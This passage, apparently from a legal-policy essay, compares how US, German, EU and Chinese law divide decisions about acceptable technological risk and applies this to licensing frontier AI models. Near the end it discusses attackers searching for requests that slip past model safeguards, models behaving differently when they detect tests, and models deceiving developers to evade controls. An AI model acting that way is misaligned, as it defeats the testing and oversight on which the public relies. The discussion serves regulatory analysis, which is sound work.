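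A president might do better with a national security law. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing only for himself in *Consumers' Research*, said the Supreme Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy, where Congress usually means to give the president flexibility. That exception may be narrow, however. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held that an emergency-powers law did not let the president impose tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. Officials still have a reason to call a dangerous model a security threat rather than a safety hazard, and they usually publish less of their evidence when they act on security grounds.

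### Kalkar and the risk that citizens must bear

In the 1970s, German companies were building a reactor at Kalkar, on the Lower Rhine, called a fast breeder because it makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. A farmer who lived nearby challenged the construction permit. An administrative court doubted that parliament had properly authorized such reactors when it passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1959, and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

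Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in August 1978 that only parliament could decide whether to allow nuclear power, because the decision so deeply affects citizens' freedom and living conditions. German lawyers call this rule the essentiality doctrine. Parliament had satisfied it by passing the Atomic Energy Act, which also covered breeder reactors. Under the American test, an agency may decide almost anything if it receives enough guidance, but the German doctrine requires parliament to decide some questions itself, however well it could have instructed officials.

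Parliament did not have to settle the technical standards. The Act allowed a license only if the applicant had taken the precautions that "the state of science and technology" required. Opponents argued that this phrase left too much to officials and experts. The court replied that an open standard protects people better than fixed rules, because it becomes stricter as knowledge improves while fixed rules go out of date. The standard also required the authority to refuse a license if a precaution was scientifically necessary but engineers could not yet build it.

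Some risk would remain even then. The court reasoned that a law requiring absolute safety would forbid almost every technology that needs state approval. It held instead that applicants must reduce the chance of serious damage until it is practically excluded by the standard of "practical reason". Citizens must bear the remaining uncertainty as a burden of living in society. The court gave no number for this residual risk and left judgments under uncertainty mainly to parliament and the government, though parliament might have to reconsider its decision if later developments undermined the reasons for it.

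The builders finished the Kalkar reactor in the mid-1980s but abandoned it in 1991 without running it, after the state government withheld further permits. Although parliament had decided to permit breeder reactors, this one remained politically unacceptable.

If German law alone governed the matter, a statute that let an agency choose whether to permit machines that might escape human control would probably delegate too much. Parliament could instead permit such machines itself and require precautions that meet the state of science. But this standard works best when the science is mature. Reactor engineers had established methods for calculating whether a pressure vessel would hold, while AI researchers have no comparable method for calculating whether a model will stay under control. Officials applying the standard to AI would therefore have to rely more on their own judgment of how much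 uncertainty to accept.

### Ways for Congress to keep the choice

Senator Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The secretary of energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which, like a bill, needs the votes of both chambers and the president's signature. Congress could change the definition by law anyway, so the clause mainly prevents the secretary from changing it alone.

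The bill also separates measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it. Developers would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing and provide their code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update describes the ban as applying to companies that do not take part in the program, not to models that test badly. The department would report the results to Congress and, within 360 days, propose a permanent system of oversight, possibly including licenses. Congress would then decide what to do about the risks.

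The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise but not lower the thresholds for computing power, revenue and AI spending that determine which companies it covers. The under secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and set each at the level that best separates models and developers that present catastrophic risk from those that do not.

The bill tells the under secretary to take account of more efficient algorithms, which can be a reason to lower the computing threshold, but it allows the under secretary only to raise it. Suppose that the computing power needed to reach a given capability halves each year. A dangerous model that takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations this year would take 0.75 × 10²⁶ next year and fall below the bill's threshold of 10²⁶. Even if the under secretary recognized the danger, covering the model would require a new act of Congress. The one-way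 rule does, however, protect small developers from an agency that wants to expand its reach.

The final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the computing threshold from 2027, but the legislature fixed a second condition, that a model must have cost more than $100 million to train. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that the price of computing has fallen steeply. The agency could have lowered the computing threshold as algorithms improved, but the law would still not have covered models whose training cost fell to $100 million or less.

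Congress cannot keep control of an agency's decisions by giving itself a veto over them. By the early 1980s it had written nearly 300 of these vetoes into statutes. Under one of them, the House canceled the attorney general's decision to let Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, remain in the country. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress is legislating when it changes someone's legal rights, so both chambers must pass the measure and present it to the president. A House committee therefore could not cancel an AI agency's decision to license a model.

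Congress can still require a joint resolution, and it can choose what happens if nobody acts. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency's rule stands unless both chambers pass a joint resolution against it and the president signs, or Congress overrides a veto. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the definition stays the same unless Congress approves a change. A deadlock in Congress would therefore leave the agency's rule in force under the Act, but keep the existing definition under the bill. Neither method always produces the more cautious result, because an agency might want to tighten a rule or relax it.

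An end date helps Congress take back a power it has delegated. Justice Neil Gorsuch has described a "ratchet effect", in which Congress can delegate a power by a simple majority but may need two-thirds of both chambers to take it back, because presidents tend to veto bills that reduce their authority. The Hawley-Blumenthal program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A president cannot veto an expiry date that is already law, but a deadlocked Congress could also let a useful program lapse.

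### Is an agency insulated from politics?

Supporters of broad delegation often hope that experts will decide based on the evidence, without political pressure. For decades Congress tried to protect some agencies from that pressure by forbidding the president to fire their leaders without a good reason. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held this protection unconstitutional for the FTC.

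In March 2025 President Trump fired two Democratic FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. The statute allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he accused them of none of these. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for him six to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such limits on removal. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues them in court. In his view, the Constitution gives that power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the people who exercise it for him.

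Roberts also denied that the old arrangement had kept politics out of the agencies. He quoted an earlier opinion saying that independent agencies are insulated "from the President" but "not from politics", and argued that they often became more obedient to Congress. Gorsuch agreed, adding that policymaking "almost always requires tradeoffs between competing values", even when experts do it. William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to the 1935 case, seems to have owed his FTC seat more to party loyalty than to expertise.

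Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, thought that Congress could reasonably keep some decisions at a distance from party politics. Her examples included nuclear energy, workplace safety and chemical hazards, and Congress might copy the regulators in those fields if it created one for AI. Protection from dismissal can make it harder for a president to fire an official for refusing to approve a favored company's model, which is useful even if some political influence remains.

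After *Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot give for-cause removal protection to the head of an AI agency that licenses or bans models. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that dozens of agencies have similar provisions, which now appear to be on "precarious legal footing". The main exception is the Federal Reserve, whose protections the Court upheld the same day because of the bank's distinct history, which an AI agency would lack.

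The Congressional Research Service suggests other safeguards, including a rule that a commission may act only with a supermajority. If the president's party held three of five seats and the law required four votes, the commission would need at least one vote from outside the party. But the same rule could stop it from acting against a dangerous model. Even without such a rule, *State Farm* would require a new president's appointees to give good reasons for repealing a safety standard.

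Congress may have more freedom to shield risk assessors from removal by the president. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, and the Supreme Court left open whether bodies that only investigate and inform exercise executive power. Congress could perhaps create an independent body to study frontier models and report to Congress. That body would probably lose its protection if it could also fine companies that refused to cooperate.

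### Speed and accountability

The best argument for broad delegation is that legislatures are slow. A bill can fail at more points than an agency rule can, and if each new test for dangerous capabilities needed an act of Congress, the law would usually describe models that developers had already replaced. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* adds that agencies can develop deeper technical knowledge than congressional offices, which cover many subjects at once.

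Supporters of narrow delegation argue that voters should know whom to hold responsible. A legislator who votes to prevent "unreasonable risk" can tell worried voters that the danger is under control, then blame the agency when it bans a popular product. *Slaughter* weakens this argument, because an elected president now answers for what the agency does. But a president can also change how much risk the agency accepts, without another vote in Congress, and a single regulation rarely decides a presidential election.

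The need to act quickly is mainly a reason to delegate the tests and estimates, since models' capabilities change much faster than people's tolerance for danger. Congress could, for example, write a numerical limit on added epidemic risk into the statute and let the agency decide which models exceed it. If one credible method put a model above the limit and another put it below, the agency could still ban or permit the model by choosing which method to use. Congress could reduce that discretion by specifying how cautious an estimate the agency must use when the evidence supports several.

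## How does the European Union divide the decision?

In *East Fork*, American judges treated the meaning of "unreasonable risk" as a question for courts. European Union courts leave that question to political institutions, and mainly check whether those institutions had scientific evidence of a real risk. The EU worked out this division in disputes over antibiotics, pesticides and beef. The AI Act follows it for some decisions, but lets the developers of the most capable models judge first how much risk is acceptable.

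### An "eminently political responsibility"

The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained its approach to precaution in the *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (February 2000). The EU's founding treaty called for precaution in environmental policy without defining it, and the Commission wanted a common method that would also stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism. Under the communication, scientists first evaluate a possible harm as completely as they can and state the uncertainty at each stage. Politicians then decide whether to act, because judging how much risk a society should accept is "an eminently political responsibility".

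The Commission distinguishes the precautionary principle from the caution that scientists often build into an estimate, for example by setting a permitted dose well below the one that seems safe in animals. It counts this built-in caution as part of risk assessment, guided by policies that officials choose in advance, much as the Red Book recommended. The precautionary principle applies when the data are too poor for such methods, for instance when scientists suspect that a product causes a disease but have not shown it.

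Politicians may then do nothing, pay for research, warn the public or ban the product. The European Commission accepted that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response, but it wanted every measure to be proportionate and consistent with the treatment of similar risks. It said no measure should aim at zero risk. It also said officials should compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of doing nothing, and consider the views of a minority of scientists if they are credible. A precautionary measure needs no end date and may last as long as the evidence remains inconclusive and the risk still seems too high for society to bear.

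The burden of proof depends on the product. According to the official EUR-Lex summary *The precautionary principle*, consumers must usually show that a product is dangerous, but producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must justify their products. Officials may shift the burden to other producers case by case, but may not do so for all products. The EU therefore applies the strong form of the principle to selected products and the weak form to the rest.

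### Pfizer and the antibiotic in animal feed

For years farmers had added small doses of virginiamycin to animal feed to make animals gain weight faster. Virginiamycin is one of the streptogramins, antibiotics that doctors can use against dangerous infections. If bacteria in farm animals became resistant and passed that resistance to people, for example through food, the drugs might stop working. Denmark banned the additive, relying mainly on a report from its national veterinary laboratory. The laboratory acknowledged that Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins, so there was no acute threat, but warned that this could change.

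The Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for an opinion. In July 1998 the committee concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It said a full risk assessment required measuring how much resistance passed from livestock to people. A few days later Denmark submitted new evidence of such transfer from an experiment on live rats. The committee replied that the experiment added nothing new.

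The Council of the EU, which consists of ministers from the member states, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives anyway, on December 17, 1998. It called the ban an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban. The company argued that the Council had pursued "zero risk" and put political expediency ahead of science, according to Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), which reprints the court's press release. The court's president refused to suspend the ban during the case because the consequences for public health would be very serious if resistance increased, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

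On September 11, 2002, the court upheld the ban. It held that political institutions decide how much risk society will bear, meaning how probable and how serious a harm must be before they act. It explained that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority" (quoted in Segnana, 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*). The Council could therefore overrule the committee on whether to ban the drug.

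But the court also held that an institution may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, "founded on mere conjecture". There must be some probability of harm, and scientists must have assessed the risk as thoroughly as the urgency allows. An institution that departs from its experts' opinion must give reasons of at least the same scientific quality.

The Council managed this without the committee's support. It drew a different conclusion from facts in the committee's opinion, and it could cite three scientific studies of how resistance spreads. The World Health Organization and other expert bodies had also recommended ending the practice. The court added that because resistance is virtually irreversible, the Council could protect a drug even though doctors still seldom used it.

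The court was more lenient about the rat experiment. It said that the institutions should normally have obtained a proper opinion on the experiment, and that the committee's one-line dismissal did not count as one because it gave no reasons. But the court excused the institutions because they already knew enough to judge the experiment themselves. In a parallel case brought by the manufacturer Alpharma, the court upheld the ban on bacitracin zinc, another of the four antibiotics, although the committee had given no opinion on that drug, because the institutions could rely on what they knew about similar antibiotics.

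Segnana thinks the court drew the line in the right place. The committee did go beyond the science when it advised that the data did not justify a ban, because that judgment depends on how much evidence one wants before acting. The ruling's weakness is that it leaves a wide gap between conjecture and proof. An institution could set the acceptable level of risk so low that almost any documented risk would exceed it, and the court set no minimum probability to prevent this. Still, EU institutions need some scientific basis for the danger itself, whereas Germany's constitutional court let parliament speed up the nuclear phase-out without new findings about the country's reactors.

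### Bees and reasonable doubt

A dispute over neonicotinoids, insecticides that can harm bees, shows how the test works now. In 2013 the Commission barred the use of three of them on maize, rapeseed and some spring cereals, but farmers could still use them on other crops such as sugar beet, according to Insurance Journal's *EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides* (2021). Bozzini and Stokes write in *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids* (2018) that Bayer and Syngenta sued in August 2013. The case went to the General Court, the lower of the two courts that make up the Court of Justice of the European Union. This court, which had decided *Pfizer* under its former name, ruled against the companies in 2018.

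The General Court explained that a company seeking approval for a pesticide must show that it meets the legal conditions. If the Commission wants to withdraw or restrict an approval before it expires, the burden of proof moves to the Commission, which needs only "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubt about whether the pesticide still qualifies. In 2021, the EU's higher court, the Court of Justice, dismissed Bayer's appeal and confirmed that once the Commission has that evidence, the company must again show that its product is safe enough.

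Suppose the evidence suggests a 30 percent chance that a pesticide fails the legal test for bee safety. Under the rule that the Benzene plurality applied to OSHA, the Commission would lose, because it would have to show that failure was more likely than not. Under the European rule it could well win, because a well-supported 30 percent chance of failure is a reason to doubt that the pesticide passes. (EU courts do not state the standard as a percentage.)

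The legal test for bees concerned the survival and development of whole colonies. Scientists agreed that killing individual bees endangers a colony, but they did not know how many had to die before the colony suffered. The court let the Commission act without knowing that number. The Commission also did not have to wait for studies still under way or give Bayer time to run new ones. If it had to wait whenever researchers were still working, it could rarely act in a fast-moving field.

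The Commission had also banned spraying the insecticides on leaves, although the European Food Safety Authority had assessed only treated seeds and granules. The court allowed this if the Commission could reasonably assume that the risks were similar. It rejected one theory of why they were similar because the studies on both sides were too weak, but accepted another because spray falls on the soil, where roots can take it up and carry it through the plant. The court therefore accepts reasoning from a tested use to an untested one when a plausible mechanism connects them.

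The Commission relied partly on a social judgment when it restricted use by amateur gardeners. Nobody had measured how often gardeners misused the products. Bayer said that about 80 percent of people read pesticide labels always or most of the time, but the survey it cited gave 66 percent, and the other 34 percent read them only sometimes or never. The court held that, when deciding how much risk to accept, institutions may consider whether officials can enforce instructions. By that reasoning, a regulator could treat an AI model with publicly downloadable weights differently from one its developer can monitor.

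EU judges also required little economic analysis. It was enough that the Commission knew the main benefits and costs of acting and not acting, including the main results of a study the companies had supplied. In the United States, by contrast, EPA's 1989 asbestos ban failed in the Fifth Circuit even though the agency had estimated its cost and the lives it would save.

The Commission can review an approval at any time, but it can withdraw or restrict one only if new scientific or technical knowledge undermines the earlier finding of safety. A Bayer spokesperson was therefore only partly right to complain that the 2021 ruling gave the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence, without even new data. The Commission was also applying stricter criteria for bees that elected politicians in the legislature had adopted in 2009.

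### Hormones in beef

Trade law divides the decision in a similar way. A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health preserves each government's right to choose its level of protection but is meant to prevent disguised protectionism (WTO, 2017). The United States and Canada used the agreement to challenge the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones.

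In 1997 a WTO panel found against the EU's ban on hormone-treated meat. On appeal, the WTO Appellate Body's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998) reversed much of the panel's reasoning. Under the ruling, a government did not need to estimate the risk numerically or show a minimum degree of risk. According to SUNS (1998), a trade news bulletin, it also did not automatically bear the burden of proving that its measure was legal. The EU still lost because it had not based the ban on a risk assessment, a duty the precautionary principle could not override.

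The Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely on a minority of scientists, but it wanted research on the specific risk. One expert, George Lucier, estimated that of every million women, 110,000 would get breast cancer, and one of those cases would come from eating hormone-treated meat. He had not studied hormone residues in meat, and the studies of those residues found the hormones safe when farmers used them properly. The Appellate Body held that his single opinion was not enough to support the ban, but it did not say that one extra cancer per million women was too small a risk to forbid.

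If there is too little evidence for a proper assessment, the agreement lets a government adopt a provisional measure, but the government must look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. Peck describes how, in a later round of the same dispute, the Appellate Body rejected a panel's strict approach, which had relied heavily on the standards that international bodies use in their own risk assessments. A government can therefore reach a different conclusion from international experts if it has done the scientific work. The agreement covers only food, animals and plants, so it would not govern a ban on an AI model.

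### What the AI Act reserves for legislators

The European Parliament and the Council wrote the AI Act's list of banned practices themselves. Article 5 forbids, among other things, social scoring, AI that manipulates people into seriously harmful decisions, and building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. The Commission reviews the list every year but can only propose changes.

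In 2026 the legislators changed the list through the Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the Act. It entered into force on July 27 and, from December 2, bans AI practices that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include these bans. Parliament and the Council added them, and the law still took only about eight months from proposal to entry into force, so a legislature can forbid something fairly quickly when the harm is visible and few people defend it. The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

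High-risk systems, including AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, are legal but must meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to the high-risk list if it falls within an area the Act already names and is at least as risky as those already listed. The Commission must consider how severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people it could affect, whether they could avoid relying on the system, and what benefits they would lose. The legislators thus gave the Commission a standard for acceptable risk without stating a number, because it can compare a new use with those on their list.

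Parliament or the Council can block such an addition within three months, or six if either asks for more time. *Chadha* established that the US Constitution forbids Congress to keep a veto of this kind. The EU treaties also reserve the "essential elements" of a subject for legislation, which resembles Germany's rule that parliament must decide the most important questions itself.

None of the bans in Article 5 prohibits a model for being too capable. The legislators judged social scoring unacceptable, but they did not specify what probability of an AI-assisted epidemic would be acceptable.

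### Who judges a frontier model

The Act instead places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced capabilities. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Sanders-Casar bill would use nearly the same threshold to impose a moratorium, but in Europe a model above the threshold may stay on the market. Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

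A developer can argue that its model is an exception but must supply the evidence. The Commission may also put a smaller model in the class because of its capabilities or reach, using criteria such as test results and the number of users. It can raise or lower the computing threshold as technology changes, subject to the same veto as changes to the high-risk list. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary of commerce raise the American threshold but not lower it.

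A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Commission. Under Article 90, it may send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The panel can do this on its own initiative, whereas the animal-nutrition committee in *Pfizer* answered a question from the Commission. The panel cannot restrict a model, and the Commission may decide not to act on an alert. If the Commission acted against the panel's advice, *Pfizer* suggests that it would have to give the court reasons of equal scientific quality.

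Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including the source code, to investigate systemic risks or to check whether the developer has followed the law when the developer's documents do not show this. The Commission must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. These measures are worded as requests, but a developer that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

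Under the Article, the Commission can demand safeguards only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Oddly, the harsher step of withdrawing a model need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably demand at least as much evidence for a withdrawal, because EU law requires the least restrictive measure that works. It might also interpret "serious and substantiated concern" much like the test in the neonicotinoid case, as requiring solid evidence but not certainty. The General Court described precaution as a general principle of EU law that covers public health and safety, so the principle should apply to a model that could help someone spread a disease.

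### Developers decide first

The Act does not specify how much systemic risk is acceptable. Developers can show they meet their duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on systemic risk.

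A company that signs that chapter writes its own criteria for accepting risk. For each systemic risk, it normally defines tiers of model capability, including at least one the model has not reached. It explains why its criteria would keep the risk acceptable and adds a safety margin for errors in its tests. It then compares the model with the criteria and may go ahead only if it finds the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce the risk first, which can mean delaying, restricting or withdrawing the model.

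This resembles the Seoul commitments of 2024, but in Europe the company must send its framework and its report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Meta and other companies that have not signed the EU's code of practice have the same legal duties and must show another way that they meet them.

The Commission can overrule a developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable. Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model will contribute to a major epidemic, and calls this acceptable. The Commission could accept the estimate, reject the conclusion and demand stronger safeguards under Article 93. If the company sued, *Pfizer* would support the Commission on how much risk Europeans should bear, because that choice belongs to political institutions. The company would do better to challenge the evidence by arguing that the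 1 in 10,000 figure was conjecture, although it would then have to explain why it had relied on the figure itself.

Letting developers decide first is practical because they know their models best, and the Commission would struggle to write criteria for capabilities that nobody has yet seen. But it also lets the party that profits from a release decide how much danger other people should accept, and that decision stands until the Commission intervenes. *Pfizer* rests on the idea that whoever makes this choice should answer to the public. The Commission answers to the European Parliament, though less directly than ministers answer to national voters, while developers answer to neither Parliament nor voters. The Commission could narrow this gap in accountability by publishing the level of risk above which it would intervene.

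### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict them and fine their developers. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission has full authority over the newest frontier models but not yet over some older ones.

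In the first two months, the Commission does not seem to have fined a frontier developer or ordered a model off the market. It may be settling problems informally. Article 93 lets it discuss concerns with a developer first and make the developer's promises binding.

A court ruling on these powers could take years. *Pfizer* lasted almost four years from the ban to the judgment, and the neonicotinoid litigation lasted almost eight. An order to withdraw a model would normally stay in force during the lawsuit unless a judge suspended it. Pfizer asked for a suspension and did not get one. If a frontier developer's request also failed, its model could become obsolete before the court decided whether the Commission had been right.

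## Who must prove what under a license?

In Europe, a developer may keep selling a frontier model until the Commission finds grounds to intervene. Under a licensing system, a regulator would have to find grounds for approval before the developer could start selling. The Sanders-Casar bill would require such federal approval, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require testing before release. Neither has passed, but American regulators have licensed drugs and nuclear reactors for decades, and China already reviews chatbots before they open to the public.

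Putting the burden of proof on the applicant also gives the company a reason to look for evidence, because it must test thoroughly to get permission to sell. A company that may sell until someone proves danger gains little from a thorough test, since a bad result could give the regulator a case against it.

### Drugs

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to send evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. But an application took effect automatically, normally after 60 days, unless the agency objected.

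This default nearly let thalidomide onto the American market. When a company applied to sell the sedative in 1960, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the review period. Meanwhile, doctors abroad found that the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and also made companies prove that their drugs work.

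OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal AI law contains a similar default. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, would have to evaluate each one before release. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Whether a model was evaluated before release would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and says that is too small for systematic testing.

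A drug company first submits laboratory and animal results to the FDA, and may begin human trials 30 days later unless the agency stops it. If the trials go well, the company applies to sell the drug and submits the full results, manufacturing details and a proposed label. The statute requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which must come from adequate and well-controlled studies. This is a stricter standard than the same phrase sets in court cases on agency rules. The FDA traditionally wanted two such studies, but since 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one with confirmatory evidence.

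The FDA must refuse a drug if its safety tests were inadequate or if the agency has too little information to decide whether the drug is safe. FDA staff make the judgment, sometimes after consulting outside experts whose advice does not bind them. In *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), the Supreme Court noted that the agency generally calls a drug safe when the expected benefit to patients justifies the risk. By this standard, a cancer drug can be safe despite a death rate that would disqualify a headache pill.

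### Nuclear reactors

A company that wants to run a reactor submits a safety analysis, often thousands of pages long, covering the design, the site and the accidents the plant should withstand. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety but does not define it. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review the analysis, and an independent committee of reactor experts also reviews it. If opponents obtain a hearing, the applicant carries the burden of proof before a licensing board. The NRC's commissioners make the final decision.

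A reactor's benefits do not count toward meeting the nuclear test. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may do so when it requires safety beyond that level. A region's need for a reactor therefore does not lower the minimum safety level the reactor must meet.

Engineers still calculate the risk of an accident from the failure rates of components, as they did when Weinberg wrote. The NRC uses 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year as a benchmark for core damage, but this is not the legal test. Experience suggests that such calculations can be optimistic. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered severe core damage (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima). That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years,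 although the designs and the quality of supervision varied greatly.

### China's review of chatbots

Under China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a service that can influence opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. This is formally a filing, but in practice officials test the model and the company waits for clearance before launching. By March 2025 the agency had cleared 346 services. The measures exempt research and internal use, so a company does not need clearance to train a model.

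The company submits its assessment along with information about its training data and safeguards. A technical document from February 2024 set out the tests, and a national standard that builds on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a company had to test its model on at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The first category of unacceptable content covered violations of "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state.

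China has reviewed hundreds of AI services without stopping its industry. Its test allows one bad answer in ten. That may be strict enough for a regulator that mainly wants to limit forbidden political remarks, but it would be far too lenient if a single bad answer could help someone start an epidemic.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests. Testers send *n* such requests, and the safeguards stop all of them. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the testers can rule out any failure rate that would make their result less than 5 percent likely. Since *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, they can rule out rates above roughly 3/*n*. Supporting the developer's claim therefore takes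 about 30,000 trials with no failures. If the safeguards fail once, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the same claim takes about 47,000 trials.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In 1999, a manufacturer withdrew its vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants, after researchers linked the vaccine to a bowel obstruction in roughly 1 in 10,000 vaccinated babies. About 10,000 infants had received it in trials before approval, too few to rule out a risk that small. To test a successor, Merck enrolled about 70,000 infants and gave the vaccine to about half of them, slightly more than the 30,000 implied by the rule of three.

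A computer can send an AI model the requests for 30,000 trials overnight. Testing whether beginners could follow the model's instructions in a laboratory would be much harder, because each trial needs a person. The number of failures also depends on how much people use the model. If they make 50,000 dangerous requests a year, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 lets through five of them on average. A developer that wanted to show a rate below 1 in a million would need 3 million trials without a failure.

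The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real use, and attackers undermine both assumptions. If testers write 1,000 variations on each of 30 known tricks, they have 30,000 requests, but the variations on a trick may all succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the testers learn only as much as they would from 30 trials, which can rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent.

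Attackers also search for requests that work rather than choosing them at random. If 1 request in 10,000 gets through, an attacker who automates 30,000 independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of finding one that works. The attacker can then reuse it or post it online, and it may work almost every time for anyone who copies it. Security therefore depends on how hard weak points are to find, and a random test only measures how common they are.

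Tests also fail to represent real use if a model behaves differently when it detects them. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test 30,000 times would not have exposed this. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, but an AI model could learn similar behavior in training without its developer intending it. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a related behavior, a model deceiving them to get around their controls, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

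### What a safety case can add

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people. Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer could argue, for example, that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, or that it would behave well even if it could do harm.

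The main advantage is that a developer can combine different kinds of evidence. Suppose an attacker who wants help with a virus must get past the model's own refusals, a separate filter and a check on the customer's identity. If 60 clean trials support a failure rate below 1 in 20 for each barrier, and the barriers fail independently, an attacker gets past all three less than 1 time in 8,000. The developer has reached that figure with 180 trials instead of 24,000. (The confidence is lower, though still at least 85 percent, because any of the three estimates could be wrong.)

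This argument depends almost entirely on the three barriers being independent. If the same phrase fools both the model and the filter, and the attacker has stolen a real customer's account, all three may fail together. In a safety case, the developer must state the assumption of independence so that a reviewer can challenge it. The reviewer could look for a single trick that defeats two barriers, or study the model's internal workings for signs that it recognizes tests.

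A safety case can also become a formality that misses real dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found in 2009 that its safety case had missed serious fire hazards, largely because the people preparing it already assumed the aircraft was safe. A regulator that relies on safety cases therefore needs reviewers whose job is to find faults in them.

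### A license for the assessor

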